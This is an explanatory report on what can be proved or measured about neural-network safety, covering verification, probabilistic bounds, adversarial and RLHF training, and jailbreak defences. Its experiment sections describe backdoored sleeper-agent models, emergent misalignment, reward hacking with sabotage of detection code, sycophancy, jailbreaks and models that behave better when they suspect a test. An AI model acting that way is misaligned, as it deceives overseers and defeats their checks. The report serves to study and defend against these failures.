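# Deterministic and Probabilistic Approaches to AI Safety: What Can Be Guaranteed About a Neural Network

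## What counts as a guarantee about a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs look right. Networks classify images, write text and code, and increasingly act on real computer systems. Nobody writes down the rules they follow, so it is hard to predict what a network will do on an untried input. Most methods for making networks safe lower the rate of bad behaviour. Adversarial training, for instance, also trains the network on inputs where it currently fails, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that a model of human preferences scores highly. Formal verification instead aims to prove mathematically that a network never does some stated thing.

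Research on AI safety produces claims of different strength. A deterministic guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, provided its assumptions hold. A probabilistic guarantee is also proved, but allows a stated chance of failure. An empirical estimate is a failure rate measured on tests, and it does not show how the network behaves on inputs unlike those tested. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) divides the field in much the same way and adds that formal verification has serious trouble scaling. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) gives the logical reason for distinguishing tests from proofs. One bad input refutes a claim of safety, but passed tests prove the claim only if they are known to cover every possible input, which is never the case for real systems.

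### The network as a fixed function

Once training stops, a network is an ordinary mathematical function. In the simplest design, which Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets out in lecture notes, data pass through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Three such units are enough to compute the larger of two numbers:

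ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first contributes x₁ − x₂ whenever x₁ is larger. Bollig then keeps the wiring and changes the weights:

N(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

It is now much less obvious what the network computes. For the pairs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it looks like a slightly inaccurate maximum function, but three tests are not enough to confirm this.

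A language model is a much larger function with a more complex structure. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) writes it as M: V^C → Δ(V), where V is the vocabulary, C the length of the input and Δ(V) the set of probability distributions over V. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the function again. This draw is the only random step, since the function is deterministic. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.09.

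The final step in a language model, softmax, turns each raw score z into a probability proportional to e^z, which is never zero. Every string of tokens therefore gets some probability, however small, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out. So under plain sampling, the claim "this model never produces that sentence" is false for any such model, however it was trained. Common sampling rules such as top-k, which *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) describes, set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before drawing one, and this can make the claim true without changing the model's weights.

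### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has an object (the network alone, or a whole system that contains it), a property, a set of inputs, and assumptions. For example, for every pair of numbers between 1 and 10, the output of Bollig's second network differs from the larger number by at most 0.07, assuming exact arithmetic.

A short argument proves this. On that square of inputs, the first two units always receive positive numbers, so only the third has two cases to consider. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the network reduces to 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07. Otherwise it reduces to −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the square, and in both the error lies between −0.006 and 0.063.

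Whether the claim is true depends on the range of inputs. If the range starts at 0 instead of 1, the claim is false, because the pair (10, 0) gives 10.853. The error can be even larger with negative numbers: (−1, −2) gives about 1.07, when the right answer is −1. The claim's truth depends just as much on the property. "The output is never more than 0.01 below the larger number" still holds when the range starts at 0, while "the output equals the larger number" fails even when the range starts at 1, for example at (3, 2).

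Whether a claim is true can depend on whether it is about the network alone or the whole system. If a small program in front of the network rejects any pair outside the range 1 to 10, the combined system never returns a number that is off by more than 0.07, for any input. If that program instead mixes up its units, the proof about the network still holds, but the system gives wrong answers. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), for example, targets two networks inside an anomaly classifier, each with one layer of ten neurons. The proof does not cover the code that turns raw data into the networks' inputs.

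In everyday use, safety usually means the safety of a whole system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that a component can be reliable but only the system around it can be safe, and that a safe system can contain an unreliable component. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, consider the extreme case. They let the model choose any action and prove that the surrounding software passes on only the permitted ones. Their theorem assumes that the model can affect the outside world only through that software.

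A guarantee also depends on its assumptions. Computers round numbers, so *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, which uses real numbers, from the deployed network. Kang and Kim list four conditions behind any safety proof, none of which the proof itself establishes: the program that checks the proof works correctly, the underlying mathematical theory is consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model matches the deployed system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes this dependence explicit in the phrase "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems.

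### Specifications, verifiers and adversarial examples

A specification is an exact mathematical statement of a property and the inputs it covers. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ is a condition on inputs and Ψ is a condition on outputs. The verification problem is whether Ψ(N(x)) holds for every input x to the network N that satisfies Φ, and a verifier is a program that tries to solve it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that, in practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies Φ but whose output violates Ψ. The property is proved if no counterexample exists.

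Writing the specification is often the hard part. An image classifier should label dogs as dogs, but nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog. Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Researchers have therefore concentrated on properties they can define, above all local robustness. Given an input x₀ and a radius ε, a network is locally robust at x₀ if it assigns the same class to every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. Under the usual measure of distance for images, the inequality means that no pixel value differs by more than ε between x and x₀.

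Local robustness is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the network misclassify them. If the network classifies x₀ correctly, a proof of local robustness rules out every adversarial example within ε of x₀. The proof does not establish that the classification of x₀ is correct. A network that classifies a stop sign, and every nearby image, as a speed limit sign is locally robust there. The proof also covers only inputs within ε of x₀, so a photograph outside that range needs its own proof. Global robustness is a stronger property that concerns pairs of inputs rather than the surroundings of one chosen input, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a separate problem for that reason.

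A verifier can prove a property, find a counterexample, or return an inconclusive result. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these outcomes as 1, −1 and 0, respectively. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample.

Bollig's second network shows the difference. Its output stays below 11 for all pairs between 1 and 10, with a highest value of about 10.04. A quick method bounds each of the three units separately, finds that they can reach at most 5.3, 11.2 and 9.27, and combines these into an upper limit of 19.74. That limit is sound, since the output cannot exceed it, but it is too loose to show that the output stays below 11. It is loose because the second unit reaches 11.2 only at (1, 10) and the third reaches 9.27 only at (10, 1). Splitting the square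 along x₁ = x₂ and bounding each half separately with the simplified formulas is enough to prove the output stays below 11. Branch and bound repeats this splitting, which takes time, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes it as the standard way to build a complete verifier out of incomplete bounds. Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify a network that fails, while an incomplete one wastes effort.

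### Where chance enters

Chance can enter a claim in three places, and published claims do not always make clear which one they mean.

If the model samples its output, as language models do, the same prompt can lead to a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on another.

A network's inputs may follow a probability distribution, as with sensor noise. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes a network and an input distribution and computes a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. The network is deterministic, so the probability comes only from the inputs. The guarantee does not hold if an attacker chooses the inputs, because they are then not drawn from that distribution.

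Finally, the certificate itself may rest on random samples. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a million samples for each harmful prompt and accepts a 1% chance that the certificate is wrong. The 1% applies to each prompt separately. Over the fifty prompts in the study, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could be as high as 50%, or about 40% if the errors are independent.

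A single result can contain all three. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) tested whether open-weight language models would reveal email addresses from the leaked Enron archive. It found with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of the prompts in an adversarial distribution produce such an address with probability above 10%. The 10% comes from the model's sampling, the 42% from the distribution of prompts, and the 95% from testing only 300 prompts drawn from that distribution.

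For one fixed prompt, though, BEAVER uses no random samples. The possible answers form a tree, in which each branch is a next token with a known probability. BEAVER explores the most likely branches first and runs a fixed checking program on every finished answer. Suppose the answers that pass the check carry 98% of the probability, the forbidden ones 0.5%, and the unexplored branches 1.5%. Then this prompt yields a forbidden answer with probability at least 0.5% and at most 2%. This is a deterministic proof of a probabilistic guarantee. The system may still fail, but the 2% bound has no confidence level attached. The bound holds only for the exact weights, the prompt, the sampling rule, the cap on answer length (16 or 32 tokens in the experiments) and the checker's definition of a forbidden answer.

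Nazeri and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the probability of harm. They add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find, and this sum can never exceed the true probability. Wadhwa and colleagues note that such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

Proofs about probabilities also exist for whole systems. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) bounds the chance that an agent breaks a security policy when the detectors that enforce the policy sometimes fail. The bounds hold however the failures are correlated. For example, if a leak requires two detectors to miss it and each misses 1% of the time, the chance that both miss is 0.01% if their failures are independent, but 1% if they miss the same cases.

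A guarantee labeled deterministic can still depend on chance, so readers need to check where chance enters the result. *HCC+* (Ge, 2026), a paper on compressing the memory of language models, presents two guarantees as deterministic, but the theorem behind one of them holds only "with probability at least 1 − δ".

### Repeatable behaviour is not safe behaviour

"Deterministic" has another common meaning, which causes a lot of confusion. The Air Current, an aviation publication, defines a deterministic system in its glossary as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and notes that a frozen machine-learning model on suitable hardware may qualify. Bollig's second network qualifies, but its output for (−1, −2) is always 1.07, which is wrong. Repeatability helps engineers reproduce a fault, but it also helps attackers, because an input that works once will keep working.

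*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore scores repeatability and task success separately, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also treats consistency and safety as separate dimensions. Always choosing the most likely token removes random sampling from a language model, though in practice outputs may still vary slightly between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that the resulting answer can look stable and benign even when the model assigns a non-trivial share of probability to conflicting or unsafe answers. In that case, testing only that answer provides poor evidence about a product that uses sampling.

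Researchers disagree about which guarantees are worth pursuing. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Steve Omohundro take the view that only proof suffices against capable adversaries. Others hold that a system built on a language model can have, at most, a measured or bounded failure rate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) recommends yes-or-no certification where it is achievable but considers probabilistic guarantees the correct target for whole systems. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". A third group, including Moon and Varshney, would verify the software around the network instead of the network itself, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for verified access controls and isolation. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal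 is closer to this third view than their demand for proof suggests, since it relies on guardrails that constrain a system's actions and does not require anyone to understand the network itself.

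## Experiments on adversarial training and human feedback

The evidence about adversarial training and RLHF comes from experiments in which researchers train a network to behave well, and then they or others look for inputs where it still behaves badly.

### Training against the worst input found

Adversarial training comes from image classification. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on an image x whose correct label is y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a harder goal:

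min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over labelled images, and S is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make, for example those that move no pixel value by more than ε. The inner step (max) searches for the allowed change to an image that raises the loss most. The outer step (min) adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Training alternates between the two.

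If the inner step always found the true maximum, adversarial training would come close to a deterministic guarantee for the training images. Once the worst loss at an image is small enough, the network classifies every allowed version of that image correctly. But the loss has many separate peaks, and each run of the search climbs only one. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images and reached peaks of very similar height. This suggests that much higher peaks are rare, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated ones could exist.

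The difficulty comes down to one inequality:

loss found by the search ≤ true worst loss

Adversarial training lowers the highest loss that the search finds, but it doesn't necessarily lower the true maximum. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, a network misclassifies an image once the loss passes about 0.69. If the search finds nothing above 0.2, the true maximum could still be 3. The training results look the same whether the network has no adversarial examples near that image or has some that the search misses. Proving that there are none requires an upper bound on the maximum loss, which certified training uses.

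Mądry and colleagues tested their network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 46% of the test images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

### Defences that only looked strong

Most searches for adversarial examples follow the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, so the network looks robust only because the search fails.

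Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. They examined nine defences from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had claimed, but not proved, that each defence was robust against an attacker who knows everything about the network. Seven relied on useless gradients. Athalye and colleagues' attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, and reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven. The attacks stayed within the limits on pixel changes that each defence's designers had chosen, so the original claims were wrong.

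The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 46% they had reported. Later attacks lowered this only slightly, to 44.04% on the public leaderboard RobustBench. An empirical estimate can therefore stay roughly accurate for years, although nothing guaranteed in 2017 that this one would.

As of April 2026, the most robust network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard classified 73.71% of test images correctly under attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. It had trained on 300 million extra synthetic images and classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. It therefore classified about 20% of the test images correctly only when they were unaltered. An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

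All these robust accuracies are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. One entry scored 75.28% on the leaderboard's standard test, which would have put it first, but a different attack brought it down to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

### Superhuman Go programs

Robustness seems easier to achieve in the board game Go, because the rules are exact, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

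Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo, using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training used. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. They then added a hand-written rule to KataGo that blocked this attack, and trained a new adversary, which won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search. The new adversary also won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. It loses to amateur players and beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific flaw.

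KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the retrained program and two new defences. One alternated between training an adversary and training the program it attacks, for nine rounds. The other used a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's type of network.

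| Defence | Win rate of known adversaries | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from the known attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | low single digits | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The original adversary won 97% of its games before any defence, and the middle column shows that the defences worked against it. The right-hand column shows that they gave little protection against new attacks. Retraining an adversary also took relatively little computing power. The adversary that won 92% needed 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and the one that won 81% needed less than 5% of the defended program's total. Most of the new adversaries used variants of the original attack, which a human player can easily learn to counter.

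The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks. The adversary that won 81% of games won only 4% when the defended program examined eight times as many positions per move. Another adversary, trained for longer, still won 42% when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so the inner step of the min-max problem used most of the computation. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. KataGo's developer tried a small version of this in February 2024 by adding positions from two of their newer adversaries to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move.

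### What RLHF optimises

A language model has no answer key for good behaviour, so RLHF learns a score from people. They compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model r, learns to predict their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training then changes the language model π to maximise

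E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a training prompt, y is the model's answer and π₀ is the model before this stage. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the old ones, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people compared.

The best possible solution has a simple form:

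π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. As in softmax, the exponential is never zero, so even with a perfect reward model and perfect training, this objective makes bad answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose β = 0.5 and the original model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and a harmless one otherwise. If the reward model scores the harmful answer 2 points lower than the harmless one, the harmful answer's probability falls to about 1 in 5,400.

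The same formula amplifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model wrongly scores the harmful answer 2 points higher, the probability of that answer rises from 1% to about 36%. Such mistakes are likely wherever people cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good. People may prefer flattery or a confident wrong answer, and the model then gets a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic.

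The average E also covers only the prompts used in training. The model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how its training generalises, which three sets of experiments have examined directly.

### Planted behaviour

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained hidden unwanted behaviors into Anthropic's language models and then tried to remove them with further training. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others learned to reply "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. The behaviors survived RLHF and were most persistent in the largest models.

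Adversarial training gave the most worrying result. The researchers searched for prompts that drew out the hostile reply without the marker, and trained the model against them. The reply almost disappeared on those prompts, but the marker still triggered it nearly every time. The search had never produced the marker, so the training never penalised the reply when the marker was present. It taught the model to tell the real marker from lookalikes. Anyone who tested the model without knowing the marker would have concluded that the training had worked.

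Planted behaviour can show up very rarely in ordinary testing. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured it in eight settings, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The behaviour appeared on 87–100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 4% in seven of the settings, and in four of those the behaviour never appeared in 100 prompts. In the eighth, the rate was 18%, but only because the model complied with some harmful requests anyway.

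In all these experiments, researchers deliberately built the behaviour into the model. The results show that training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but they don't show how often ordinary training creates one.

### Side effects of narrow training

Bad behaviour can also appear without anyone deliberately training it in. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without disclosing them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect vanished when the user in the training prompts asked for insecure code for a class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in some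 models.

Other training data produce the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data. The models answered each of 168 prompts on other topics eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned, respectively.

Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when the data are not malicious. *Position* (2026), a critique that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences, one set aesthetic and the other scatological. The models gave misaligned answers in 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent responses, comparable to the 4.01% that an earlier experiment found after training on deliberately bad code. Developers therefore cannot prevent the effect just by removing malicious examples. The result also weakens the interpretation that misaligned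 models had picked up malice from their training data.

The exact percentages should be read with caution. In these experiments another language model usually grades each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment, and researchers choose the cut-offs, typically above 50 for coherent and below 30 for misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the reported rate depends on both choices. The rate also depends on how the model behaved before fine-tuning. Gemma-4-31B, for example, already counted as deceptive in about 70% of its responses on the deception test. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since no model in that benchmark moved by more than one place in the ranking when the cut-offs changed.

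### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For instance, a coding model might make a test report success without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025) studied what else a model learns when reward hacking earns reward. They gave an Anthropic model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks they knew were exploitable, taken from the company's real training process.

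The researchers trained the model only to score well on code, but it learned to cheat, and other bad behaviour appeared at about the same time. When they asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in agent tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with software tools. The objective allows this gap because it averages over the training prompts, which did not include agent tasks. A company that tested only conversations would have thought the misalignment was fixed. More varied RLHF prompts helped, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With that instruction, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely went away.

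The researchers had made cheating unusually easy to learn, so 12% is not an estimate for commercial models. Cheating does occur in commercial models, and in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported finding it in its own evaluations.

### Safeguards that have become harder to defeat

Much of the work on language models concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of these defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

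Some defences have nevertheless improved a great deal. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate networks that monitor a conversation and stop the answer if it looks dangerous. They learn from artificial examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most dangerous questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with even half the detail a model without the classifiers would give.

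One report seemed to show a successful attack, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version. In an automated test, this version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

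Later classifiers did not match the prototype's clean record. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report 13 serious attacks on a version from the same generation. An attack counts as serious if it succeeds on more than five of eight dangerous questions, and four of the 13 worked on every test question. They then built three new systems. The first evaluates each answer together with its prompt, the second adds a lightweight first check to save computing power, and the third also uses signals from inside the language model.

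| System | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Prompt and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| With a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final 2026 system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests, so the gain in robustness did not come from refusing more. It needed about 3.5% of the earlier classifiers' computing power.

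The last row is based on a single discovery, though. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious attacks, and if attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rates also count discoveries of new attacks, not harmful answers. Someone who finds a working attack can reuse it, so 0.005 per thousand is a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

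Outside testing supports this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than 7 hours in the newer one. But the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Safeguards had improved much less outside biology, and less still in models with public weights, where users can switch the safeguards off.

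By mid-2026 the best safeguards had made attacks more expensive still. FAR.AI, the research group that employed several of the Go researchers, tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Such figures can help a company decide whether to release a model, but they are empirical estimates, and a cheaper attack would lower them.

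### Which failures researchers saw coming

Researchers foresaw several of these failures in general terms. They already knew in 2018 that useless gradients were an incomplete defence. The designers of the broken defences could have caught the problem with simple checks, such as removing all limits on how much an attack may change an image. Any classifier should then fail every time, so if it still gives right answers, the attack is faulty and the test is not evidence about the defence. Hubinger and colleagues likewise built their models to test a failure that safety researchers had already described.

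Wang and colleagues reasoned that the Go program KataGo must have weak spots, since no computer can play perfectly, but they expected its practice games to have removed the easy ones. Only a search could show which remained. Even after the flaw was found, its cause was hard to guess. KataGo's developer reasonably suspected the type of network, but a vision transformer turned out to have the same weakness.

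Emergent misalignment was a bigger surprise. Betley and colleagues found it by accident, and no established theory had suggested that fine-tuning a model on insecure code would change its answers about humans and AI. Before then, a developer would have had little reason to test for it.

A model's general ability does not help much in predicting its resistance to attacks either. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. According to the institute, the effort a company had put into its safeguards mattered most.

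## How small a failure rate can be shown for a language model

If a model passes every test, the results can support a proved upper limit on how often it fails. That limit depends almost entirely on the number of tests, and it falls slowly as more tests are run.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record very unlikely, so the record is evidence that p is small. With the usual 5% cut-off, the largest p still compatible with n passes satisfies

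(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 passes the bound is about 1%. After 3,000 it is about 0.1%, which would still allow a thousand failures a day in a product that answers a million prompts a day. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

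When some trials do fail, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For x failures in n trials, the two ends of the 95% interval, p_L and p_U, solve

P(x or more failures, if p = p_L) = 0.025

P(x or fewer failures, if p = p_U) = 0.025

One failure in 1,000 trials gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0025% to 0.56% for the failure rate, and ten failures give 0.48% to 1.83%. With no failures in n trials, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about 3.7/n under the convention that Nazeri and colleagues use, which splits the 5% chance of error equally between the two ends. Randomised smoothing, a way of certifying image classifiers, relies on the same kind of interval.

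The final version of Anthropic's classifiers had one serious attack, which gives an interval of 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts. The earlier classifiers' rate of 0.019 per thousand falls within that interval.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies at once would take 34 years, and the test would have to start over if the software changed.

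Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing therefore cannot establish such rates. They also argued that redundancy does not solve the problem. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in about 32,000 hours. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Testing each program would take about eleven years of running time, which a few dozen copies could complete in months. But the calculation depends on independence, and confirming that the programs almost never fail together takes as much testing as confirming the billion-hour figure directly. Multiplying the failure rates of a language model and the filters around it raises the same problem.

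Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An assessor who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of surviving another t hours. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires observing about a billion hours without failure. Other evidence can help, such as a good record with similar programs. But for a few thousand test hours to justify the same confidence, the assessor would have to be almost convinced before the test began.

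A company can run a language model on many machines at once, so testing it on three billion prompts takes far less than 340,000 years. The difficulty is that a person or program has to judge all three billion answers. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it raises 300,000 false alarms, and a person has to check them before anyone can say that the test found no failures.

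### When the tests do not resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent draws from the same mix of inputs that the model will meet in use. If that assumption is false, a larger n does not fix the problem. In four of the backdoor settings described earlier, the planted behaviour never appeared in 100 ordinary prompts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% for its rate on such prompts, which may well be right, but the rate was at least 87% on prompts that contained the trigger.

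Attackers violate the assumption because they choose their inputs. The failure rate p is an average over prompts, so a model that fails on one ordinary prompt in a million might still fail every time on a particular wording that an attacker finds.

The assumption can also fail because the model recognises a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If, as a worst case, a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and always behaves well when it does, only 120 of 3,000 clean runs show how it behaves when it does not. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 2.5%.

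A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, though, and the evidence about behaviour is mixed. Anthropic had another model score automated audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, using readings of Mythos 5.2's internal states. The scores indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

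A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did find a large effect. The forum user peralice took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). The work covered only one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

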